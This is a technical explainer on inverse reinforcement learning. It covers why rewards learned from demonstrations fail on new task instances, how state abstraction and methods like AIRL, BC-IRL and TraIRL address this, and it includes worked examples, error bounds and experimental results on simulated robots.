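# Carrying learned rewards to unseen task instances through state abstraction

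## Rewards learned from behaviour, and why they fail in a new instance

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation the agent can be in, higher for the situations it should seek. Engineers use IRL when good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to specify. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced aerobatic manoeuvres. But a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour in the original setting often produces poor behaviour in a new one, such as a robot with a different body, a floor with different friction or a different patient. One remedy is to infer the reward on a small set of features that the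 old and new settings share.

### A robot with different legs disabled

The Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test, can illustrate the basic terms. At each time step, the robot is in a state s, which in one common version is a list of 27 numbers, mostly joint angles and velocities. It takes an action a, a set of torques on its joints. The dynamics T(s' | s, a) give the probability that the next state is s'. A reward r(s) scores the state, and is high when the Ant runs forward. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return.

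Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, made several versions of this robot by disabling different pairs of legs. Every version takes the same torque commands for every joint, but a disabled leg does not respond, so the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. Each version is a task instance, meaning a concrete form of the task with its own dynamics. The learner has expert demonstrations in the source instances but none in the target instance, where it must train a policy with the reward it carries over. In one experiment, one source ant has legs 1 and 2 disabled, the other has legs 0 and 3 disabled, and the target ant has legs 1 and 3 disabled.

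Different dynamics also change the state density, which is how often a policy visits each state. An ant dragging two disabled legs passes through joint angles that an ant with all its legs working seldom reaches, even when both run forward as well as they can.

### From behaviour to reward

The usual way to set up IRL comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that an expert produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, with probability

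P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one with a single extra unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes by the expert are therefore improbable but not impossible. The formula holds for deterministic dynamics; when chance affects the next state, the transition probabilities enter as further factors. Learning consists of adjusting the reward until the demonstrated trajectories are as probable as possible. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the adjustment stops when the model's expected feature totals equal the expert's.

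The same idea applies to single actions. A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected sum of γ^t (r(s_t) + H(π(· | s_t))), where H is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choice in that state. The probability that it takes an action grows exponentially with the reward and entropy expected to follow. This version allows for random dynamics. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

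There was good reason to expect a reward to transfer better than a copied policy. A policy for the Ant specifies torques for one particular body, and a small change in the dynamics can make it useless, but the aim of running forward stays the same. Ng and Russell, in a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes, called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says only that learned rewards can "potentially" generalise across robot platforms.

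Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this expectation on the Ant in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, trains a network to tell the expert's steps from the learner's and extracts a reward from that network. They learned a reward from an intact ant, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 on the altered body and failed to move forward. A new policy trained on the learned reward found a different gait and scored 130.3, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward therefore transferred better than the policy, but training on it still gave much lower performance than training on the true reward.

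### One behaviour, many rewards

Behaviour does not determine a single reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under it. The maximum-entropy formula rules out the zero reward because it would make all trajectories equally likely, which is a poor fit for an ant that reliably runs forward.

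Another family of alternatives is harder to exclude. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Along a trajectory, the term added on entering a state cancels the term subtracted on leaving it, once the later step is discounted. Over a long run only −Φ of the starting state is left, and no action can change that. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the problem. Demonstrations from one instance are therefore not enough to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Researchers call a reward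 identifiable when the data determine it up to changes that do not affect behaviour.

Shaping would be harmless if the learned reward always depended on the true next state. A reward that depends only on the state and action instead has the source instance's dynamics built into it, because those dynamics determined s' when it was learned. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that Φ is 10 when the ant is moving and 0 when it is standing still. In the source instance, a standing ant that pushes with its front legs starts moving, so shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. The next step subtracts 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the two terms cancel. If the front legs are then disabled, pushing with them leaves the ant standing, but the learned reward still adds 9 for the push and subtracts nothing on the next step. The best policy under this reward may well be to keep pushing with the disabled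 legs forever.

Fu and colleagues observed this failure in small problems. In one with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn dynamics, the reward they learned over states and actions was a shaped version of the true one. After the dynamics changed, a policy trained on it did only marginally better than random. A learned reward that depended only on states matched the true reward and led to optimal behaviour. In a maze whose walls moved between training and test, agents trained on state-action rewards took the old route, which was now blocked. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the reward to states, which removes the shaping when the dynamics meet a connectedness condition and the true reward also depends only on states.

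Researchers are still working on this problem. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that demonstrations in one environment entangle the reward with that environment's structure. Demonstrations from several instances can separate the two if the dynamics differ enough, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

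### A reward fitted only where the expert went

Even when the reward is a function of the state alone, the data constrain it only in the states that the expert and the learner visit in the source instance. In other states, its value is whatever the neural network happens to output.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a point that moves in a plane towards a goal at the centre. Four demonstrations of five steps each approach the goal from different sides. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the centre from every direction. AIRL instead learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low everywhere else. BC-IRL learned a smooth reward centred on the goal. It trains the reward with a different objective from AIRL's. After each policy update, it changes the reward so that the next policy will match the expert's actions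 more closely. Since the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to give useful guidance in states that no demonstration contains.

Szot and colleagues then trained fresh policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the original ones. The final squared distance to the goal was 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, which had given 0.08 from the original starts. With f-IRL, another maximum-entropy method, the distance rose from 0.08 to 1.04. The dynamics never changed and every reward depended on the state alone, so absorbed dynamics cannot explain these increases. These figures are means over three training runs, though, and the standard error on AIRL's 0.53 is 0.78. An exact version of the maximum-entropy method also generalised with little loss, giving 0.30 from the original starts and 0.36 from the new ones. When they gave AIRL's policy three times as much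 training, it reached the goal, because the arms of the X meet there. This suggests that the reward outside the demonstrations was more uninformative than wrong in this example.

A harder test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal in 20 steps. The goals in the 100 demonstrations lay inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the test goals came from a larger cube. The table gives success rates for new policies trained on each learned reward, and for policies copied directly from the demonstrations by behaviour cloning (fitting the expert's actions) and by GAIL (adversarial imitation).

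| Side of the goal cube | Trained on BC-IRL's reward | Trained on AIRL's reward | Copied by behaviour cloning | Copied by GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

When the goals were close to the demonstrated ones, both rewards clearly outperformed copying. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward had no advantage left, and training a new policy on it worked no better than reusing an old one.

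These experiments changed where the point or the arm started and where it had to go, so they bear on a change of body only by analogy. The analogy is close, because a disabled leg also moves the robot into states that the demonstrations did not cover. The failure can also be worse than a flat reward. *GIFT* (2026), a method for robot rewards, gives the example of a reward learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush. That reward may assign arbitrary values to states that contain modelling clay, even if both objects play the same part in the task.

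### Learning the reward on the torso

In the Ant example, disabling different legs changes the distribution of leg states but leaves the distribution of torso states mostly the same. Gui and Doshi therefore propose learning the reward as a function of the torso state. The source ant's particular way of moving its legs then cannot directly affect the reward, and a target ant that runs well will spend its time in torso states that appear in the data from the source instances.

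A state abstraction is a map φ from full states to a smaller set of features, so that several states can share one abstract state. An abstract reward depends on the state only through φ(s). If φ keeps the torso's motion and ignores the legs, two ants whose torsos move alike receive the same abstract reward. Ziebart and colleagues used an earlier version of this idea in 2008, with features chosen by hand. They learned one set of weights from thousands of taxi trips in Pittsburgh, which had different destinations but were described by the same 22 features, such as miles of each road type and numbers of turns. TraIRL, Gui and Doshi's method, learns the features from the demonstrations instead. When Gui and Doshi altered the Ant's 27 state variables one at a time, the learned features responded most strongly to the torso's forward velocity.

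That velocity describes only part of the torso's state and leaves out its orientation. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the intact ant ran sideways, but the ant with disabled front legs had to turn and face forward before it could crawl. If the learned reward had also favoured the intact ant's orientation, it would have penalised the only gait available to the disabled ant.

Gui and Doshi measure how far apart two instances are by the 1-Wasserstein distance between state densities, which is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose forward speed takes only the values 0, 1 and 2. A source expert spends 10%, 30% and 60% of its time at these speeds, and a target expert spends 20%, 30% and 50%. Moving 10% of the mass from 2 to 0 turns the first distribution into the second, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Now suppose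 the angle of one leg also takes the values 0, 1 and 2. In the source the leg is disabled and stays at 0, and in the target it spends a third of the time at each angle. A third of the mass must move by 1 and another third by 2, so the distance is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

When states have many dimensions, optimal transport is too hard to work out by hand, so a network called a critic estimates the distance. The critic is trained to give high scores to one set of states and low scores to the other, typically the expert's and the learner's, but the scores of two states can never differ by more than the distance between those states. The largest possible gap between the two average scores equals the 1-Wasserstein distance. In the speed example, a critic that returns the speed achieves this gap, with averages of 1.5 and 1.3.

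Gui and Doshi estimated the distance between their experts on both the full states and the learned features. On the full states, the two source ants were 1.78 apart, and the source with legs 1 and 2 disabled was 2.82 from the target with legs 1 and 3 disabled. On the learned features, these distances were 0.33 and 0.71. They read the drop as a sign that the abstraction brings the instances together. However, the two spaces have different scales, and a map that merely shrank every state towards zero would also lower the distances. Relative to the gap between the sources, the target was farther away on the features (2.2 times that gap) than on the full states (1.6 times). A small distance is also not enough by itself, because a map that sent every state to the same point would reduce the distance to zero but make the reward the same for running and standing still.

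## What the features must keep for the reward to survive

The distinctions between states that an abstraction φ can safely drop depend on how the abstract states will be used. Most of the theory concerns planning, in which an agent chooses actions based only on abstract states. An abstract reward requires less of φ than planning does in one respect and more in another.

### Five kinds of abstraction

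*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Its state is a pair of coordinates, x across the hallway and y along it. Since x doesn't affect how soon the agent gets out, φ(x, y) = y is a sensible abstraction. It reduces a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states.

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the ways to make "no bearing" exact into five types. Abel restates their definitions, which use Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Q* is this value when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

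| What φ preserves | Two states can share an abstract state only if they have | Planning on abstract states always finds an optimal policy | Merged states always have equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | the same reward for every action, and the same probability of moving to each abstract state | Yes | Yes |
| All values | the same Q for every action, under every policy | Yes | No |
| The optimal values | the same Q* for every action | Yes | No |
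| The best action and its value | the same best action, with the same Q* | Yes | No |
| The best action only | the same best action | No | No |

The conditions become weaker down the table, so an abstraction that meets one also meets all those below it. The last column follows from the definitions and matters most for transfer. A value adds present reward to later reward, so two states can have equal values for different reasons. For example, one state might give a reward of 0.9 and lead to nothing afterwards, while another gives no reward but always leads to a state with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 0.9 whatever the agent does, so every type except the model-preserving one allows φ to merge them. If new dynamics block the way out of the second state, its value falls to 0 while the first is still worth 0.9.

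Computer scientists call the model-preserving condition bisimulation. The hallway meets it, because all the cells in one row have the same reward and the same chance of leading to the next row. Few realistic problems contain states that match so exactly, so Norm Ferns and colleagues proposed a graded version in 2004, the bisimulation metric. For a reward that depends only on the state, it can be written as

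d(s, u) = |r(s) − r(u)| + γ · max over a of W(T(· | s, a), T(· | u, a))

where W is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, with d itself as the distance between individual states. Two states are close if they have similar rewards now and lead to states that are close in turn. Exact bisimulation corresponds to a distance of zero. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, applied the exact condition to three standard test problems (moving between four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door) and found that it merged no states in any of them.

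### Same best action, different reward

At the other end of the table, preserving only the best action allows a lot of merging, but it can destroy the reward by merging states whose rewards differ. Suppose an instance has two states, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. In every source instance, the left button takes the agent to A and the right button takes it to B, wherever it starts, so the expert always presses left. A and B share a best action, so φ can merge them, and an agent that copies the expert loses no reward in the source instances.

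In the target instance, the buttons work the other way round. The abstraction merges A and B, so an abstract reward has to give them the same score, say 0.5. Every policy then earns the same return under that reward, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer either button. Under the true reward, an agent that starts in B and keeps pressing left collects nothing, while one that keeps pressing right collects 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The demonstrations contained the expert's preference for A, but the abstraction discarded it. The other four types would have kept the two states separate, since A was worth 10 in the sources and B only 9.

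Walsh, Li and Littman report a related failure in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, where they carried abstractions from source problems to target problems. Their algorithm, GATA, solves each source problem and keeps every state variable that matters in at least one of them under the chosen type of abstraction. It then plans in the target with only those variables. In their grid world, a state consists of the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter, and the number of colours and counter values differs between instances. GATA kept X, Y and the colour when the abstraction had to preserve the optimal values, X and Y when it had to preserve the best action and its value, and only X when it had to preserve just the best action. Planning with X alone produced a suboptimal policy in the targets.

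This failure has a different cause from the two-button failure. In the grid world, a policy that depends only on X can be optimal, but a planner given only X averages over states with different values and may choose a different policy. Training a policy on an abstract reward in the full state space avoids this problem.

### A policy that still sees the full state

Suppose the target hallway has a hole in the left half of one row, and an agent cannot climb out of it. Cells in that row now lead to different places, so φ(x, y) = y no longer preserves the model, and an agent that observes only y cannot steer around the hole. The reward for reaching the exit still depends only on y. If only the reward uses φ and the policy takes both coordinates as input, the agent can learn to keep right. Similarly, the Ant's policy needs its leg positions as input, but a reward for running forward can be computed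 without them.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which merging two states mixes up both transitions and rewards. From a first state, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Taking action a again leads from 2a to state 3 with a reward of 0, but from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If φ merges 2a and 2b, the outcome of an action in the merged state depends on what the agent did before, so no abstract model can be faithful to the original. The mixed-up transitions don't harm a policy that sees full states, but the mixed-up rewards do, because the reward is attached to the action taken in the merged state. If it were attached to being in state 4 instead, merging 2a and 2b would not harm the policy.

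Learning on abstract states is also difficult because the mix of full states behind each abstract state changes with the agent's policy, so the abstract dynamics shift while the agent is learning them. Abel tested R-Max, a learning algorithm with strong guarantees on full states, in a small chain of states. With an abstraction, it did not get close to the optimal policy. Keeping the full state for the policy avoids this but makes the learning problem in the target larger.

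An abstract reward therefore requires only half of the bisimulation condition. States that φ merges must have equal or nearly equal rewards, but their transitions can differ in any way.

### How much return an inexact reward can cost

"Nearly equal" can be made precise. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the abstract one, and suppose that |r(s) − r̂(φ(s))| ≤ ε in every state of the target instance. Write V_r(π) for the expected return of policy π in the target under reward r. If both rewards score the same run, their scores at step t differ by at most γ^t ε. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), this gives for any policy

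|V_r(π) − V_r̂(π)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

Now let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the abstract one. Then

V_r(π*) ≤ V_r̂(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V_r̂(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V_r(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The outer steps use the first inequality, and the middle one holds because no policy beats π̂ under r̂. Training on the abstract reward therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound holds for any target dynamics because the argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses the same standard argument to justify answering a request for one reward with a policy computed for a nearby one. The argument also works for soft-optimal policies if the return includes the bonus for randomness, because a given policy earns the same bonus under both rewards.

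With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1. This is a useful guarantee if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the highest possible return is then 10. For the merged states A and B, worth 1 and 0, the best single score is 0.5, so ε is 0.5 and the bound is 10, which every policy satisfies. The actual loss from pressing the wrong button was 9, so the bound is only slightly pessimistic here.

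Guarantees for planning on abstract states are much weaker. Abel considers abstractions that merge states when their rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε. With rewards of at most 1 and n abstract states, the bound on the loss, as later corrected, is 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and ten abstract states, the bound is 91, about nine times the highest possible return. Planning may still work well in practice, but the theory does not guarantee it.

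Demonstrations determine a reward only up to changes such as potential shaping and rescaling, so the bound for abstract rewards should be read as requiring r̂ to be close to some equivalent version of the true reward, not to its original values. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that removes such differences before comparing two rewards, and proved that the loss from optimising the wrong reward goes to zero as the distance does. *STARC* (2023) argues that the loss should be measured relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies, and that EPIC does not bound this relative loss. The bound 2ε/(1 − γ) has the same weakness. If the best and worst policies in a target differ by only 0.8, a guarantee of losing at most 1 rules out no policy.

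Also, nobody can measure ε from demonstrations, because that would require the true reward. The bound therefore describes what a good abstraction has to achieve but doesn't provide a way to test whether an abstraction achieves it.

### Why fewer features help when the states shift

A limit on the error in every target state is also a lot to ask of a neural network. An average is more realistic, and it explains why dropping features helps at all. Write e(s) for the reward error |r(s) − r̂(φ(s))|, and d_S and d_T for the state densities in the source and the target. If d_T(s) ≤ C · d_S(s) for every state, then

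Σ d_T(s) e(s) ≤ C · Σ d_S(s) e(s)

so the average error grows at most C-fold when the reward moves to the target.

In the earlier speed example, the ratio is largest at speed 0, where the target expert spends 20% of its time and the source expert 10%. C is therefore 2, and the average error can at most double. For the leg that was disabled in the source, two of the three target angles have zero density in the source, so no finite C is large enough. The guarantee therefore covers a reward on speed alone, but not one that also depends on leg angle.

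Dropping features cannot increase C. The density of an abstract state is the sum of the densities of the full states that φ merges into it. If each full state's density in the target is at most C times its density in the source, the same is true of the sums. Rescaling the features also leaves C unchanged, although it changes the 1-Wasserstein distance.

The smaller C is valid only if the error is the same across full states that φ merges, which holds when the true reward depends only on φ(s). If some leg angles strained the motors and the expert cared about that, the error would vary among states with the same speed, and the target ant could spend its time at the angles where the error is large.

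To bound the lost return using the average error, we must also assume that C covers both the states visited by the best policy in the target and those visited by the policy trained on r̂. If it does, and the densities discount later steps by γ^t, the loss is at most 2C/(1 − γ) times the average source error. For an error of 0.01, C = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.4. The trained policy is harder to cover because it is trained to reach states where the learned reward is high, including those where it is high by mistake.

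A φ that maps everything to one point achieves the ideal C = 1, but its reward error is large even in the sources. A good abstraction must keep both C and the error small.

### A preference that the sources never tested

Sometimes both look small in the sources and the reward is still wrong. Suppose a delivery robot should receive 1 for each step along its route, less 3 whenever it is within a metre of a person, but all the demonstrations come from empty buildings. The expert would have behaved identically with a penalty of 0 or 300, so the data can't distinguish these cases. An abstraction that drops the distance to the nearest person fits the demonstrations perfectly, and a method that rewards compression will select it.

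In a busy target building, a robot that pushes through a crowd at every step earns −2 per step, or −20 in total with γ = 0.9. Under the learned reward, its total is +10. On the full states, C would have been infinite, because the target includes positions near people and the sources had none. This would have been the only warning that something was missing, and abstraction hides it. Once φ has removed the feature, the two densities may match exactly and C falls to 1, although the condition that makes the smaller C valid no longer holds.

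Keeping every feature would not have recovered the preference either. A reward network on full states would have output arbitrary values near people because it had no data there. But an engineer comparing the state densities could at least have seen that this data was missing.

Only new information helps here, such as a source instance with people in it or a person who names the feature. In the two-button case, the demonstrations contained the preference, and a better abstraction would have kept it. Because GATA keeps any variable that mattered in at least one source, a single busy building could be enough, but without one the rule offers no protection. Walsh and colleagues warn that the selected variables may be insufficient when the sources are few or the target is rare.

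### Abstraction as compression

The five types either allow a merger or forbid it. Another line of work treats abstraction as a trade-off in which every extra abstract state has to pay for itself. Abel, with Dilip Arumugam, Kavosh Asadi and others, applied this idea to an expert's behaviour. They look for the abstraction that minimises

(number of abstract states) + β × (expert's value − value of the best policy on the abstract states)

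averaged over the states that the expert visits. A small β favours compression and a large β favours performance.

This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so their algorithm, DIBS, minimises a substitute from information theory. It replaces the number of abstract states with the entropy of their distribution, roughly the number of bits needed to record which one the agent is in. It replaces the loss in value with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the abstract policy's action probabilities are from the expert's. DIBS assigns each original state to an abstract state that is common and whose policy is similar to the expert's in that original state. It then recomputes how common each abstract state is and averages the expert's action probabilities within it. It repeats these steps until little changes, reaching a local optimum that may not be the best solution overall.

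The main theorem is meant to show that the original objective is small whenever the substitute is small. Its proof bounds the loss in value by √(2k) times the largest possible value, where k is the average divergence. The proof relies on a lemma that allows any weighting of the states. This lemma is false in general, because two policies can agree in every state with nonzero weight and still differ in states reached later. If the weights are the expert's discounted state density, a bound of this form holds for the return from the start, with an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ).

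Abel tested DIBS on an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, with the goal in one corner and an expert that acted at random 5% of the time. With a single abstract state, the policy's value was about 0.45 below the expert's. Two abstract states were nearly enough to match the expert. At β = 1, DIBS produced four, which roughly grouped the cells by the direction in which the expert moved. Q-learning learned fastest over 100 episodes with this abstraction, but after 1,000 episodes it did better on the full states.

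Grouping cells by the expert's direction preserves behaviour, so it sits at the weak end of the table. DIBS would merge states A and B, since the expert presses left in both. Abel made four versions of the grid, each with the goal in a different corner, and merged two cells only if DIBS had merged them in all four. This allowed far less compression at large β. For continuous states, a related method from the same group learns one abstraction from several training tasks and has a guarantee for new tasks. The guarantee assumes that training and test states come from the same distribution, and a change of dynamics breaks that assumption.

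The method that Rosas proposed in June 2026 compresses something closer to what a reward needs. It measures the cost of merging with a bisimulation metric instead of an expert's actions, and it can merge actions as well as states. Its central theorem concerns an agent that estimates optimal values on an abstract problem. The error of these estimates in the original problem is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

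The learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the abstract problem, and the abstraction error measures how different the merged states are. If the learning error is 0.02, the abstraction error is 0.1, and γ is 0.9, the bound is 1.2, and eliminating the learning error would lower it only to 1. Rosas therefore starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

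By an information-based count, this procedure reached optimal performance with 32% of the original state-action pairs in the four rooms problem, 16% in the taxi problem and 13% in the key and door problem. In the four rooms, the savings came mainly from states; in the taxi problem, they came mainly from actions. In a fourth problem, keeping a ring of computers running, the share of information needed for near-optimal performance fell as the number of computers grew. All four problems were small, with known rewards and dynamics. The experiments included no expert to learn from and did not test whether an abstraction that sufficed in one instance would suffice in another.

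The metric would keep A and B a full unit apart, because its first term is the difference in reward. Its other term depends on one instance's transitions, and an abstract reward does not need it. But a learner that has only demonstrations cannot calculate the difference in reward, because it does not yet know the reward, so it has to learn the features and the reward together.

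## Learning shared features and a reward from several source instances

TraIRL learns the features and the reward from the same expert trajectories. Gui and Doshi supply 50 trajectories for each source instance, listing states but not actions. The experts are simulated robots that they trained on the true reward with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for finding soft-optimal policies. TraIRL is not given the true reward, but it can run its own policies in the source instances, and it learns by comparing the states these policies visit with the states in the expert trajectories.

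### Matching the expert's state density

The method builds on *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), which works on full states. *f-IRL* looks for a reward whose soft-optimal policy visits each state as often as the expert does. It uses only the expert's state density, not the actions or the order of the states, so an engineer can write down the desired density instead of demonstrating the behaviour. In one experiment, the density specified for a two-jointed robot arm was a bell curve around the target position of its fingertip.

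f-IRL repeats three steps. It trains a policy on the current reward, compares the policy's state density with the expert's, and adjusts the reward to bring the two closer. The adjustment is the hard part, because the reward affects the density only by way of the policy, and finding a new policy takes more training. Ni and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the effect of a small change in the reward from the current policy's trajectories alone. When the 1-Wasserstein distance measures the difference between the densities, the formula is

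∇W = −(1/(αT)) · cov( Σ D(s_t), Σ ∇r(s_t) )

Here D(s) is the critic's score for a state, ∇r(s) is the derivative of the reward with respect to the reward network's parameters, T is the trajectory length, and α is the weight on the randomness bonus. Both sums run over the steps of one trajectory. The covariance is taken across the learner's trajectories and is positive when the two quantities tend to be above average together. Because of the minus sign, the distance shrinks when the reward rises on trajectories whose total score is above average. The derivation is exact for deterministic dynamics, which is a fair description of the simulated robots in these experiments.

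Ni and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards were usable by training new policies on them from scratch. With rewards learned from a single expert trajectory, the new policies earned between 82% (Ant) and 102% (Half Cheetah) of the expert's return on four standard robots. Transfer to a different body was much weaker. On the ant with two shrunken, disabled front legs that Fu and colleagues had used, a policy trained on f-IRL's reward scored 141, close to the 130 for AIRL's reward and less than half the score for the true reward. The best of several runs with up to 50 demonstrations reached 233. Matching densities on the full state of one body gives a reward that works well for that body but still depends on it.

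### One encoder and a decoder for each source

TraIRL therefore matches densities on learned features, written z, instead of full states. An encoder network computes these features and serves as the abstraction φ. The compression is fairly mild, from 27 state variables to 16 features for the Ant and from 17 to 10 for Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane.

The encoder is part of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and then rebuild it. For each feature, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and z is a random draw from the corresponding normal distribution. A second network, the decoder, tries to recover the original state from z. TraIRL has one encoder for all the sources but a separate decoder q_i for each source i. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective is

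L_VAE = Σ_i ( −E[log q_i(s | z)] + λ · KL( p(z | s) ‖ N(0, 1) ) )

where p(z | s) is the encoder's distribution and N(0, 1) is the standard normal distribution. The reconstruction term, −E[log q_i(s | z)], is large when the decoder gives the original state a low probability. If the decoder's spread is fixed, it amounts to the squared error of the reconstruction.

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and the standard normal distribution. For a feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every state, the divergence is zero, and the feature is noise that contains no information about the state. A feature that records something precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, has a divergence of 3.8. At the default weight of λ = 0.1, this adds 0.38 to the loss, so training keeps the feature only if it reduces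 the other loss terms by more than that.

Separate decoders let the encoder leave out whatever is constant within a source. If legs 1 and 2 of one ant never respond, that ant's decoder can learn their usual positions by itself. A single decoder for both ants would need z to include which ant the state came from.

However, the encoder can still record which source a state came from, because no term in this loss directly penalises differences between the sources. The reconstruction term also encourages the encoder to keep the angles of the working legs, which a reward for running does not need. An autoencoder by itself retains what varies most in the data, whether or not it matters to the expert.

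### A critic that also shapes the features

The critic supplies the missing connection to the expert's preferences. It takes z as input, and training maximises

E_expert[D(z)] − E_learner[D(z)] − λ_GP · E[ (‖∇D(z)‖ − 1)² ]

The difference between the two averages is the score gap, which estimates the 1-Wasserstein distance. The last term, the gradient penalty, enforces the limit on how fast the critic's scores can change. It penalises the critic when its slope differs from 1 at points sampled on straight lines between expert and learner features. The limit is therefore only approximate, and how well it holds depends on the weight λ_GP.

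One critic scores states from all the sources without receiving the source as input, so a feature that marks good running in one ant but poor running in the other is of little use to it. The same objective also trains the encoder to produce features on which expert and learner are far apart. The encoder could increase this distance without finding better features, since multiplying every feature by 10 also multiplies the distance by 10. The KL term limits this by penalising means far from zero.

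Features that separate the expert from the learner are not necessarily the features the expert cares about. Early in training, the learner's ant differs from the expert's in speed, but also in how it moves its legs. As the learner improves, the remaining differences should increasingly be those that matter for the reward, but training does not guarantee this.

### From the critic's scores to a reward

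The reward is the output of another network, R(z), with parameters θ. In the December 2025 version of the method, each update moves θ in the direction

Σ_i cov( D(z), ∇R(z) )

where the sum runs over the sources. This is f-IRL's covariance on abstract states, with the sign reversed because the update should reduce the distance.

A small example shows why a covariance appears. Suppose the only feature is forward speed, with values 0, 1 and 2, and the agent can choose its speed freely at each step. The reward network is three numbers, R(0), R(1) and R(2), all starting at zero. A soft-optimal agent chooses speed k with probability proportional to exp(R(k)), so at first it spends a third of its time at each speed. The expert spends 10%, 30% and 60% of its time at speeds 0, 1 and 2, as in the earlier example. The best critic again returns the speed itself, so the gap is the expert's mean speed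 minus the agent's, or 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

Write p_k for the learner's share at speed k. If R(k) rises by a small amount δ, p_k rises by p_k(1 − p_k)δ, and the share of every other speed j falls by p_j·p_k·δ. The learner's average score therefore changes by

p_k · (D(k) − average score) · δ

The factor in front of δ is the covariance between the critic's score and the derivative of the reward with respect to R(k). This derivative is 1 at speed k and 0 at the other speeds. The table shows the result of one update with step size 1.

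| Speed | Expert's share | Learner's share | Score minus learner's average | Change in reward | Learner's new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 33% | −1 | −0.33 | 23% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 32% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% | +1 | +0.33 | 45% |

The learner's average speed rises from 1 to 1.22, and the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.28. With further updates in ever smaller steps, the shares approach the expert's. By then R(1) exceeds R(0) by ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and R(2) exceeds R(1) by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

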